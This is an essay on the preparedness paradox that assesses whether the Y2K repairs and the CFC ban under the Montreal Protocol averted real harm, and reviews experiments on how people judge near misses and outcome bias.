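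This calculation is too confident. By the rule of thumb doctors use when a record shows no adverse events, seeing no failures in 1999 is compatible with an expected number as high as three, which would mean five or six in 2000. The argument also works better for accounting software than for embedded controllers. Accounting software processes future dates, so much of it had already encountered the year 2000. A controller that checks only the current date would give no early sign of failure, and Gartner's own chart showed failures of embedded systems jumping at the new year.

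Even so, Thomas drew much the same conclusion at the time. He told Columbia Engineering that by late 1999 he was fairly confident all would be well, because there had not been a large and growing number of failures. He still stockpiled dried food and filled his baths with water.

### What Anderson found at Cambridge

Anderson published his findings on 11 December 1999, three weeks before the outcome was known. He sat on the committee that prepared Cambridge University for Y2K. The university had more than a hundred departments and institutes and about thirty colleges, which between them treated patients, ran dangerous laboratory equipment and housed students. He considered the university a good sample of small and medium-sized organisations.

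Each department listed its systems and tested them or asked the suppliers. Most of the systems were fine. Many of the rest were personal computers that only needed someone to reset the date in January. On a few machines a wrong printed date didn't matter, such as a heart monitor whose tapes doctors read immediately. Some research teams had built their own instruments and could repair them late without inconveniencing anyone else.

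The more serious faults were in equipment that would have failed without a software patch, including the university's major scanners. The suppliers delivered those patches in time. The university replaced systems that had no patch, including several radiation counters, two building access systems and three intruder alarms. Anderson found a workaround for each. If an electronic door failed, for example, someone could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour.

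He concluded that no bug found so far would have seriously affected the university's operations, even if everyone had ignored it until January. He called the work "instructive rather than effective" and thought small business owners who did nothing were probably acting rationally.

The survey is good evidence that an ordinary organisation gained little from its own checking, but weaker evidence that Y2K itself was harmless, because the scanners worked thanks to their manufacturers' patches. Staff had also patched the university's central accounting system after a replacement project ran into trouble. Anderson thought they could have managed without the patch by running two copies of the system side by side or writing cheques by hand. That would work for a department that issues 200 or 300 cheques a month, but not for a bank. He still thought a large company might collapse because it had failed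 to repair its central systems, and he had heard rumours that at least one British bank was deceiving itself about its readiness.

Anderson had also given the university a forecast in July 1998, when the repairs were well under way.

| Outcome | Anderson's odds |
|---|---|
| Serious national disruption, such as power cuts of more than 48 hours or a failure of the banking system | 5% |
| Lesser but significant disruption, such as failures of local utilities | 15% |
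| Indirect disruption from business failures overseas | 60% |
| No measurable damage to the economy | 20% |

He meant the 5% only as a rough order of magnitude, high enough to justify a contingency plan, so the calm does not refute it. His forecast did worst on disruption from overseas, which he had thought the most likely outcome. His odds also took into account that many organisations were already making repairs, so they don't show what he would have expected if nobody had acted.

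By December 1999 he had examined the systems and was much less worried. He now thought Britain's main direct risk was public panic. He complained that journalists had given his earlier warnings massive coverage and found his reassurance boring.

### How little did Italy do?

The dispute over Italy depends partly on whether it really was unprepared. Quiggin writes that the countries of Europe had done "little or nothing" about the fault. Thomas cites figures that don't fit this description. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body created under United Nations auspices to coordinate national efforts, had compared countries by dividing IDC's estimates of their 1999 spending by their number of telephone lines, a rough stand-in for how many digital systems each country had.

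| Country | Y2K spending in 1999 | Telephone lines in 1997 | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | about $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

Italy spent $2.5 billion in 1999, which was half the American rate and not "little or nothing". IDC estimated total American spending over all years at $134 billion, or nearly $780 per line. If Italy spent almost nothing before 1999, its total per line was about an eighth of the American total. Italy therefore prepared late and cheaply, and the calm there shows that such preparation was enough, but not what would have happened without any.

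Bulgaria, which spent $2 per telephone line, comes closer to supporting Quiggin's argument. It also had no serious disruption, although a country can have many telephones and still run its power stations and hospitals by hand.

Sweden spent $318 per line, more than any of the other 49 countries in the index. Some analysts cited by the Senate committee thought Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person as the United States. These figures contradict Quiggin's claim that only English-speaking countries mounted a large official response.

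Defenders of the repairs say countries such as Italy could make them cheaply because others had gone first. In 1996 engineers expected to pay $1–2 to repair each line of business software, and more than $4 by 1998 because of a shortage of programmers. Instead the cost fell to a few cents as automated tools improved. Early starters had also learned which kinds of equipment were at risk, so latecomers did not have to test everything. Suppliers had corrected products that they sold worldwide, and multinational companies had repaired their foreign branches. Where there was no time for repairs, staff stood by to run things manually.

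Quiggin replies that if Y2K had really required engineers to check vast numbers of individual devices, tools and advice from abroad could not have saved Italy. He is right about embedded devices, which means that most of them never needed checking. Business software was different because an automated tool could search millions of lines of code for dates, wherever the code was.

His other reply is that Australia could have copied Italy and waited. One country could have done so, but not every country could, because the tools became cheap only after someone had paid to develop them. Waiting was also risky, because in 1996 experts expected the price to rise. The low cost of Italy's preparations is weak evidence of what the first countries to act should have spent.

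### A verdict by type of system

Repairs averted a threat to the large systems that run banks, payrolls and benefit payments. These systems use dates constantly, tests found many faults in them, and some faults that engineers missed did real damage. The International Y2K Cooperation Center concluded that many financial and business systems would have stopped completely without repairs. It had an interest in saying so, but the leading sceptics largely agree about these systems. Anderson was still worried about them in December 1999. In *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years after the event, Quiggin lists critical systems that need exact timing as the critics' one exception. In the comments, he accepts that the repairs were a success for big organisations whose critical systems relied on correct dates.

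Society might have coped better than the engineers feared. Anderson recalls the Bishopsgate bomb in London in the early 1990s, which destroyed the computer systems of hundreds of firms. Some banks lost access to their data for days, but nobody reported a firm going out of business. The comparison is imperfect because a firm that loses its computers to a bomb can restore its software on new ones. With Y2K, the backup copy would have had the same fault as the original, and programmers could have needed months to repair it. Without the repairs, there would probably have been weeks or months of missed payments, wrong bills and lost records, and some companies would have failed. That would have been serious, but far short of the collapse of civilisation that some people predicted.

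Warnings that embedded chips would bring down power grids and telephone networks were largely a false alarm. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of embedded chips would fail. According to the Senate committee, analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Many of the faults would have done little harm, since a "failure" often meant a machine recorded the wrong date and kept working.

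Quiggin explains why one might have expected this. A device often loses the date when someone changes its battery, so a sensible designer would not build a machine that stops whenever the date is wrong. Some industrial machinery did depend on dates, however. On 31 December 1996, the control system of an aluminium plant subtracted the number of days counted that year from 366. Because it was a leap year, the answer was zero, which the system could not handle. It shut the plant down and damaged equipment. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania heard about the failure in time and avoided it by switching to manual control. This was a leap-year fault, not a Y2K fault.

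Testing was needed to find out how few chips would fail, but far fewer people could have done it. Hospitals across Britain wrote separately to the same equipment makers and received the same evasive replies. The government agency responsible for medical devices had refused to collect and share the makers' answers because it could not verify them. One shared set of tests would have been cheaper and probably more reliable.

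Most small firms had little to gain from their own Y2K programme. According to Cannabis Business Times' *Small Businesses Ignoring Y2K*, the US Small Business Administration reported that 1.5 million small firms planned to wait and see, and no wave of closures followed. These firms still depended on others' work. Some American shops charged customers twice because they had not installed a free update for their card software, and a small trucking firm in Portland could not open its accounts for a similar reason. The sensible policy was to install suppliers' updates, keep paper copies of important records and fix anything else when it broke. That would not have been enough for a hospital laboratory, where an error can go unnoticed.

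Nobody can say what percentage of the money this verdict applies to. Quiggin complains that Australia's official account of a A$12 billion effort was 17 pages long, with no attempt to compare costs with benefits. The American council's report was about 30 pages long and mostly described the council's own activities. Governments had the best chance to find out which repairs had been worthwhile in early 2000, when firms still had their test records and the staff who had done the work.

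### How Y2K came to be remembered

Immediately after 1 January 2000, most Americans credited repairs for the small number of Y2K problems. Four days before that date, 59% had considered the warnings a necessary precaution and 38% an overreaction, according to Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate*. When pollsters asked on 2 January why there had been so few problems, 63% credited the time and effort spent on repairs and 32% said the problems had not been serious to begin with, according to CBS News' *Poll*.

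By January 2000, officials were already defending the work. In USINFO's transcript *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), the White House coordinator John Koskinen said that the calm showed the repairs had succeeded. In February the International Y2K Cooperation Center complained that its national coordinators' biggest problem was now "second guessing by those not directly involved". The Senate committee titled its final report "Crisis Averted" and judged the spending necessary because the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999 had made inaction too risky. This reasoning defends the decision to spend, and is compatible with the committee's own finding that the risk from chips had turned out to be tiny.

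Phillimore and Davison (2002) noted in *A precautionary tale* how little discussion there had been afterwards about whether the huge expense of Y2K repairs was justified. The usual answer was that it had been worth it "just to be on the safe side". They found it odd that companies and governments which routinely opposed precautions against global warming had taken such expensive ones against a computer fault. Others used Y2K to argue against environmental precautions. An opinion piece in Times Higher Education, *Time to speak up against the doom merchants*, listed the bug that "failed to show" alongside decades of warnings about pollution and overpopulation.

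In 2005 Quiggin wrote that the sceptics were widely accepted to have been right. In 2017 Thomas complained that people often used Y2K as an example of an exaggerated threat, or as a reason to ignore experts on climate change. For the twentieth anniversary, a Newsday writer observed that people who remembered Y2K at all remembered it largely as a joke. The writer disagreed with them, as did many other journalists who looked back, including one in The Spectator who wrote that "Nothing happening was no accident". These articles don't seem to have changed many minds. In January 2024 YouGov asked Americans aged 30 and over to choose between two descriptions of Y2K, and only 14% chose the one that credited the people who had managed it.

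| Poll of Americans | Favourable to the warnings or repairs | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 28 December 1999 | Warnings were "necessary precautions": 59% | "Unnecessary overreactions": 38% |
| CBS News, 2 January 2000 | Few problems because of "time and effort spent fixing them": 63% | "Problems not serious to begin with": 32% |
| YouGov, January 2024 | "A serious problem which was effectively managed": 14% | "An exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources": 68% |

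The polls asked different questions, so the fall from 63% to 14% is not an exact measure of how far opinion moved. YouGov's unfavourable answer combined two claims, that the problem was exaggerated and that the work was wasteful. This left no good option for someone who thought banks needed repairs but microwave ovens did not, and 18% said they were unsure. Many of YouGov's respondents were also children in 1999. Still, wording and age are unlikely to account for such a large reversal.

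In early January 2000, when news about the repairs was fresh, most people credited them for the quiet outcome. Opinion turned at some point in the following years, after the repair programmes had closed and the people who ran them had moved on to other work. The quiet outcome was therefore not enough by itself to make most people dismiss the threat. Forgetting the repairs may have mattered more, although no series of polls tracks the change closely enough to confirm this.

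Some people in the industry had also given the public good reason for distrust. Thomas admits that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat to sell equipment and services, and that others exaggerated it to get action. Stuart Umpleby, of George Washington University, reports that the manager of a large British Y2K project expected the effects to be small but kept this from his superiors because he needed their commitment to get the changes made.

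The 68% are therefore partly right. The threat from embedded chips was exaggerated, and small firms wasted time and money. But they are wrong to extend this to the systems that pay wages and move money between banks. Even so, YouGov found that more Americans approved than disapproved of how companies and the government had handled Y2K. Many people evidently think the problem was exaggerated but do not blame those who prepared for it.

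## The ozone layer and the measured effect of banning CFCs

The harm prevented by protecting the ozone layer is much easier to demonstrate than the harm prevented by Y2K repairs. Some of the damage appeared before governments acted, the chemistry is well understood, and scientists have measured the results every year since. The protection has also lasted, and governments have extended the treaty behind it, the Montreal Protocol, several times since signing it in 1987.

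### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet-B radiation. This radiation damages DNA, so greater exposure raises the risk of skin cancer. Large increases in ultraviolet can also damage a plant's tissues, restrict its growth and impair photosynthesis, according to Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance*. Crops damaged in this way would yield less.

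Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases made of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam because they do not burn, are not very poisonous and react with almost nothing. This last quality is also what makes them dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. Two reactions follow:

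Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen behind. The captured oxygen atom then combines with a free oxygen atom to form more ordinary oxygen, which releases the chlorine to react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a harmless compound.

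Ozone loss is much faster over Antarctica. Each winter a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air over the continent, and the air gets cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn the harmless chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight easily breaks up. When the sun returns in spring, the chlorine destroys a large share of the ozone within weeks, causing the seasonal thinning known as the ozone hole. The hole closes when the vortex breaks up and air from elsewhere flows in, so its size in any year depends on the weather as well as the amount of chlorine.

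### From the 1974 warning to the ban

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in Nature that CFCs would destroy ozone, before anyone had measured any loss. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978 and a few other countries took similar steps, but other uses of the chemicals kept growing.

In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this, because modellers had left out reactions on cloud particles. The original warning had therefore understated the danger, at least over Antarctica. MIT News' *Study* describes how the chemist Susan Solomon led expeditions there in 1986 and gathered evidence that CFCs were the cause. The most convincing measurements came from aircraft that flew into the ozone hole in August and September 1987 and found ozone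 falling where chlorine monoxide rose. Those results came too late for the negotiators in Montreal, who signed the treaty on 16 September, before the science of the hole was settled.

The 1987 treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century, which would not have stopped chlorine from building up in the stratosphere. Governments agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. By November 2026 the treaty's members had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that administers the treaty.

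### The world without a treaty

Every country shares the same stratosphere, so none can show what would have happened without the treaty, and scientists have had to simulate it. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, used a model in which sunlight, chemistry and winds affect one another. They assumed that nobody regulated ozone-depleting substances and that production grew by 3% a year, which would make it ten times the 1987 level by 2065.

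In *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, Young, Harper and colleagues (2021) also assumed growth of about 3% a year, and they added the effect of ultraviolet damage to plants. Damaged plants take up less carbon dioxide, which leaves more of it in the air to warm the planet.

| By | Simulated result without controls | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 17% of the world's ozone gone, compared with 1980 | 2009 |
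| 2050 | Ultraviolet in Europe and the United States stronger than in today's tropics | 2021 |
| 2060 | Sunburn-causing radiation more than doubled in northern mid-latitude summers | 2009 |
| 2065 | 67% of the world's ozone gone | 2009 |
| 2100 | About 2.5°C of extra global warming | 2021 |

In the 2009 model, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stays about constant until 2053, then falls almost to zero by 2058. By then the tropical stratosphere has cooled so much that the reactions behind the Antarctic hole start there too. Someone who judged the threat by that layer alone would have seen nothing wrong for decades, until about five years before the ozone there was almost gone.

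Of the 2.5°C of extra warming, 1.7°C comes from the CFCs, which are strong greenhouse gases and would cause this warming even if they did not harm ozone. The other 0.8°C comes from damage to plants and is less certain, because it depends on how plants would respond to far more ultraviolet than they get now. Young and colleagues modelled a range of plant responses and got between 0.5 and 1.0°C, with 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon in plants and soils. They modelled vegetation in general and did not estimate lost harvests.

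The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2020 that the Montreal Protocol would prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. The true figures are probably lower, since people exposed to much stronger ultraviolet radiation would have covered up or stayed indoors.

Both models assume, implausibly, that governments would have let CFC production grow for another eighty years or more while the ozone hole spread and skin cancer rose. Paul Young said "we can hope that we never would have reached the catastrophic world" he had simulated. But even a delay of ten or twenty years would have done lasting damage, because the most common CFCs stay in the air for roughly 50 to 100 years and nobody has a way to remove them.

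The figure for 2020 is therefore more useful than the later ones. It assumes only about thirty more years of growth at 3%, and CFC production had grown much faster than that in the 1960s. The actual loss of ozone worldwide has stayed at a few percent. The two models are not independent evidence, since Paul Newman and Luke Oman worked on both. A better test is whether ozone in the atmosphere has changed as the chemistry predicts now that chlorine is falling.

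### How scientists separated the ban from the weather

Ozone over Antarctica has increased since the early 2000s, but that alone doesn't show that the CFC ban caused the increase. A run of mild winters could also make the hole smaller, and greenhouse gases affect ozone by changing temperatures and winds in the stratosphere. Solomon's team reported signs of recovery in 2016 but could not say with much certainty how much was due to the ban.

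Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) used a method from climate research in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*. They ran many simulations of the same atmosphere. In some, neither greenhouse gases nor ozone-depleting substances changed, so any trend in ozone was natural variation. In others, only greenhouse gases rose, and in the rest, only ozone-depleting substances fell. For each simulation, they recorded how ozone changed in every month and at every height.

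As chlorine levels fall, ozone recovers more in some months and at some heights than in others. Weather might by chance produce the same total increase in ozone, but it is much less likely to produce the same pattern, or fingerprint. The team looked for this pattern in satellite measurements that began in 2005. It became clearer as the record grew longer, and by 2018 the match was better than natural variation would be expected to produce, with 95% confidence.

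Solomon summed this up for MIT News as 95% confidence that the hole is recovering. More exactly, if there were no recovery, weather would produce a match this good no more than about 5% of the time. Laboratory work and aircraft measurements independently support the chemistry, and someone who already accepted it should be more than 95% sure of the recovery. The team also found that ozone-depleting substances had made springtime ozone more variable, which made the recovery harder to detect.

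This result concerns only the link from falling chlorine to rising ozone. It is easier to establish that the treaty reduced chlorine, because CFCs have no significant natural source, production was growing when governments signed, and concentrations in the air began to fall after factories closed.

### The ozone layer in 2026

The last two years show that a single year's ozone hole is a poor measure of the recovery. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992. Its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. Its average extent in the peak season was 9.6 million square miles, more than twice the area of the United States, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026).

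The weather systems that usually disturb the polar vortex were weak in August and September, so the vortex stayed large and a bigger area was cold enough for ozone loss. Chlorine had not suddenly increased. Newman estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (very roughly 10–20%) larger with the chemical levels of 2000. This estimate understates what the treaty achieved because it compares 2026 with the worst year for chlorine, not with a world in which CFC production kept growing.

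A sceptic could fairly complain about how agencies present these results. The title of WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* claims too much, since one small hole cannot confirm a trend. When a large hole followed, officials attributed it to the weather. If agencies attribute small holes to recovery and large ones to weather, no hole could ever count as evidence against recovery. Spee criticised the witch trials for the same fault. WMO's own *Ozone and UV Bulletin 3* (2025) had warned that changes in air movement cause most of the variation from year to year and can hide the long-term recovery. The same changes can also exaggerate it. The case for recovery depends on the pattern over many years, and a long run of large holes in ordinary weather, while chlorine kept falling, would be strong evidence against it.

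WMO and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) sponsor a full scientific assessment every four years. The executive summary of the latest one has been published, and the full report is due at the end of December, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The 2022 assessment projected that, if policies stayed in place, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The level of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to what it was before the ozone hole appeared.

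The ozone layer may recover later than projected. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues reconsider that exemption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that emissions of these chemicals and space debris could together delay recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

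### Attempts to recast the danger as a false alarm

In September 1995, three months before American production of CFCs was due to end, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives chaired by the Republican Dana Rohrabacher held a hearing that challenged the science. His colleague Tom DeLay had introduced a bill to repeal the ban, and another colleague, John Doolittle, had introduced one to delay it. The physicist Fred Singer testified that the evidence did not justify such a fast phase-out.

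Sceptics at the time often argued that volcanoes and sea spray release far more chlorine than CFCs do. This is true near the ground, but that chlorine dissolves in water and most of it rains out before reaching the stratosphere. Satellites had also detected hydrogen fluoride in the stratosphere, about as much as CFCs would produce as they broke up, and no natural source could account for it. Three weeks after the hearing, Molina and Rowland won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen. Neither bill became law, and CFC production ended on schedule apart from a few exempt uses.

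The 1995 challenge was mostly not an example of the preparedness paradox. The ozone hole was close to its largest, so there was no absence of harm to misread, and businesses and car owners were about to bear the cost of replacing CFCs. One of the sceptics' examples was closer to the paradox. In February 1992 NASA had warned that severe ozone loss might occur over the Arctic that winter. The weather turned milder, the loss did not occur, and critics called the warning a false alarm. Lucky weather, rather than the ban, had prevented the harm that year. The Arctic later lost unusually large amounts of ozone in the springs of 2011 and 2020.

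Matt Walsh, a conservative American commentator, gave a much closer example of the paradox in July 2022. He suggested on Twitter that people had spent years stirring up panic about the ozone layer and then stopped talking about it, as if the problem had gone away by itself or had never been serious. Scientists and journalists replied that governments had banned the chemicals responsible, and that the hole still opened every spring. The ozone hole also still gets news coverage. ABC News published *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) the day after the US midterm elections.

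Walsh was right that the ozone layer gets much less attention than it did around 1990. But people stop talking about a threat whether it was averted or was a false alarm. We need the chlorine and ozone measurements to tell which this was, and Walsh did not discuss them.

It is hard to say how many people agree with Walsh, because no poll seems to have asked whether the ozone threat was well managed or exaggerated, as YouGov did for Y2K. In 2010, researchers at Yale found that most Americans wrongly believed the ozone hole contributed to global warming. People who confuse the two problems may assume that the ozone layer is still getting worse, which is the opposite of Walsh's mistake.

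The treaty continued to expand regardless of what the public believed. In September 2022, two months after Walsh's post, the US Senate approved the treaty's latest amendment by 69 votes to 27, with support from both parties.

### Why the treaty lasted

Richard Stolarski, a scientist who worked on the 2009 model, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the Montreal Protocol to work as well as it did. Two episodes from the protocol's later history help explain its success.

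In 2016 governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the treaty. Companies had adopted HFCs as substitutes for CFCs. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and their use was growing by 10–15% a year. Under the Kigali Amendment, industrial countries will cut them by 85% by 2036 and developing countries by 80 or 85% in the following decade or so. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) records that 175 of the treaty's 198 members have ratified it and that world production and consumption peaked in 2023. It projects that the cuts will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

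The Kigali Amendment shows that governments were willing to extend the Montreal Protocol almost thirty years after it was signed. They added HFCs to protect the climate, and because the treaty already had the rules, staff and money to limit this kind of chemical, so the amendment is not evidence that they still feared for the ozone layer.

The other episode began in 2018, when Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported in Nature that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 25% since 2012. Countries had reported almost no production of it since 2006, so someone was producing it illegally. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found foam manufacturers in China who used it because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 another team used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government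 cracked down, and by 2019 world emissions had returned to about their level before the rise.

There is only one Montreal Protocol, so nobody can measure how much each of its features contributed. But the treaty covers many chemicals in many uses, and comparing them gives some idea.

Cheap substitutes probably mattered most. Once a company had redesigned its refrigerators and sold its old equipment, it had little reason to ask for CFCs back, and the companies making the substitutes had good reason to oppose their return. The ban has been weakest where cheap substitutes were lacking. Foam makers cheated when the illegal gas was cheaper, and factories that need ozone-depleting chemicals as ingredients kept their exemption. The Ozone Secretariat finds that HFCs are likewise harder to replace in medical inhalers and aircraft fire suppression, which lack good alternatives.

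Not all substitutes for CFCs were cheap when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and some did not yet exist. The prospect of a ban gave chemical companies a reason to develop them. The availability of substitutes is therefore a better explanation for why the ban lasted than for why governments agreed to it.

Trade rules help to explain why every country joined. The treaty forbids members to trade CFCs with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers or customers and could not profit by taking over the business that members had given up. Developing countries also receive money to make the change. In November 2026 members agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million unspent from earlier years. Trade rules have mattered less so far for the Kigali Amendment. Most countries have already ratified it, although its ban on trade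 with non-members does not begin until 2033. Some may have joined with that date in mind.

These rules make it costly for one country to leave, but they would not stop the members from agreeing to weaken the treaty together. The rules therefore don't explain why the large producers continue to support it. The most likely explanation is that substitutes are cheap.

Scheduled reviews explain why the treaty became stricter. Scientists report at least every four years, whether or not anyone is worried, and members can then speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers without each country having to ratify the change. Work on the 2026 assessment followed a timetable set well in advance, and NOAA listed deadlines for drafts, outside review and a final meeting in Geneva. The reviews don't themselves give governments a reason to act, but they ensure that governments regularly consider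 whether to. Without them, the inadequate cuts of 1987 might have stayed in force for much longer.

The ozone hole had its greatest effect early on, when it turned a prediction into a measured loss and gave newspapers a picture to print. Within three years of the original treaty, governments went from halving CFCs to banning them. The hole's influence since then is harder to judge. It did not deter the foam makers, and few people outside the field could say how big last year's hole was. But CFCs last so long that the damage has continued for decades after the ban, and the hole remains as evidence against claims that the danger was imaginary.

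Solomon expects that by about 2035 there may be a year with no ozone hole at all, some thirty years before the Antarctic ozone layer is due to recover fully. The ban will still be needed during those decades, but in more and more years there will be no visible hole to remind people of the threat.

Continuous measurement would then matter more. It has already revealed illegal CFC-11, which nothing else in the treaty could do. Countries' own reports showed no problem, and the extra emissions were far too small to notice in the size of the hole. Measurement worked in that case because a government then closed the factories. The atmosphere now also contains more HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, than countries' reports can explain. Members responded in November 2026 by encouraging one another to share data voluntarily and asking for more research.

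In September 2026, WMO warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). Two months later, the treaty's members discussed adding stations in regions that have few, particularly in the global South. They agreed that the stations were important but not on how host countries would run them, and adopted no decision. Scientists could trace the CFC-11 because South Korea and Japan already had instruments downwind of the factories. If a factory started up in a region without such instruments, scientists might see world emissions rising but have no good way to find the source.

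## How people judge a danger that did not strike

Polls show that Americans came to see the Y2K threat as exaggerated, but not what changed their minds. Experiments are better at identifying the cause because researchers can describe the same danger to two groups and vary only what happened last time. Most of these experiments are about people who escaped harm by luck, and very few are about the situation in the preparedness paradox, where people escaped because somebody had protected them.

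### Lucky escapes

*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) reports two experiments with hypothetical hazards. In the first, participants chose how much flood insurance to buy. Those who knew of an earlier near miss, in which good luck had prevented flood damage, bought less than the others, and some of them bought none, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*. Specialists in risk and natural disasters made the same choice as members of the public.

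In the second experiment, participants decided whether to evacuate before a hurricane, and the researchers varied the probability that it would cause damage. Those who had escaped an earlier storm by chance were again less willing to leave. Their extra confidence was a mistake, because people who already know the probability of damage learn nothing more about it from a storm that happened to turn out to sea. When the probability is uncertain, people applying Bayes' rule would modestly lower their estimate of the danger after a storm did no harm.

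How people interpret an escape strongly affects how they respond to the next danger. A family whose street stayed dry may think "we were safe" or "we were almost hit". In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur (a "resilient" near miss) underestimated the next danger and took more risks. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened (a "vulnerable" near miss) took more precautions. The pattern held for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling.

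Even a little visible damage can stop a near miss from reassuring people. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, told some participants about an earlier hurricane that did no harm, others about a near miss with obvious bad consequences, and a third group nothing about the past. People who heard about the harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than either of the other groups. They were also more optimistic in general, which partly explained their choices, but no fonder of taking risks. If this applies to prevention, the most successful protection is also the most likely to make people complacent, because it leaves no damage to remind them of the danger.

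A near miss may not change people's estimates of a hazard's probability. Dillon suggests in *Close encounters* that it instead changes how dangerous the hazard feels. Someone might still accept that a flood has a 20% chance of reaching the house, but find that chance less frightening after escaping the last one. Survey questions about likelihood alone would not detect this change.

Dillon and her colleagues count an escape as a near miss only if it owes something to chance, but some accounts of their research make it sound as if it were about prevention. For example, AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, a commentary for workplace safety professionals, describes a resilient near miss as one where you did a good job of preventing the accident. Dillon's participants seem to have mistaken good luck for a sign that they were well protected. People subject to the preparedness paradox make nearly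 the opposite mistake, since they really were well protected and conclude that they didn't need to be. Both mistakes can lead people to take too few precautions.

### Real storms and a real fire

Hurricane Dorian let researchers study a near miss outside the laboratory. In late August 2019 forecasters expected it to strike Florida, and it grew to Category 5, the highest level, before turning away. In *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2023) surveyed 871 people in flood-prone areas by telephone as the storm approached, and reached 255 of them again several months later.

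Average worry about flooding fell from 2.6 to 2.4, a small but statistically significant drop. Concern about the consequences of a flood, its perceived yearly probability, and the damage people expected did not change significantly. This fits Dillon's suggestion that a near miss changes people's feelings more than their estimates.

But this is weak evidence that the escape made people complacent. The first survey took place during an emergency, when worry was presumably higher than usual, and nobody had surveyed these people before the storm formed. Their worry may only have returned to normal. The study also had no comparison group of similar Floridians whom Dorian had never threatened. Only 12% of the people contacted for the first survey took part, and about half of them were 65 or older.

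*Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* reports that residents saw significantly less risk after the fire than before it, but were more inclined to take nine protective measures. A fall in perceived risk therefore does not necessarily mean that people will drop their precautions. In this case the fall may have been reasonable, since a fire that burns the vegetation near a town leaves less fuel for the next one.

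Dillon also cites a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of people in South Carolina who had evacuated in 1996 for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to leave again.

### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 in five studies with students. In one case, a physician decides to perform a heart operation to relieve a man's chest pain, although 8% of patients die from the operation. Students rated the decision higher when the man survived than when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. When asked, students agreed that the outcome should not affect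 their ratings.

Outcome bias, an obvious possible explanation for the preparedness paradox, could make the decision to prepare look either wise or foolish. The absence of disaster is a good result, so the decision should look wise. It looks foolish only if people think of the result as money spent for nothing. Many Americans seem to have judged Y2K in both ways at once, calling the problem exaggerated without blaming those who prepared for it.

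When people take no precautions and escape harm, outcome bias makes their gamble look like good judgement. A town that cancels its flood defences and stays dry for ten years, for example, has saved money and suffered no damage.

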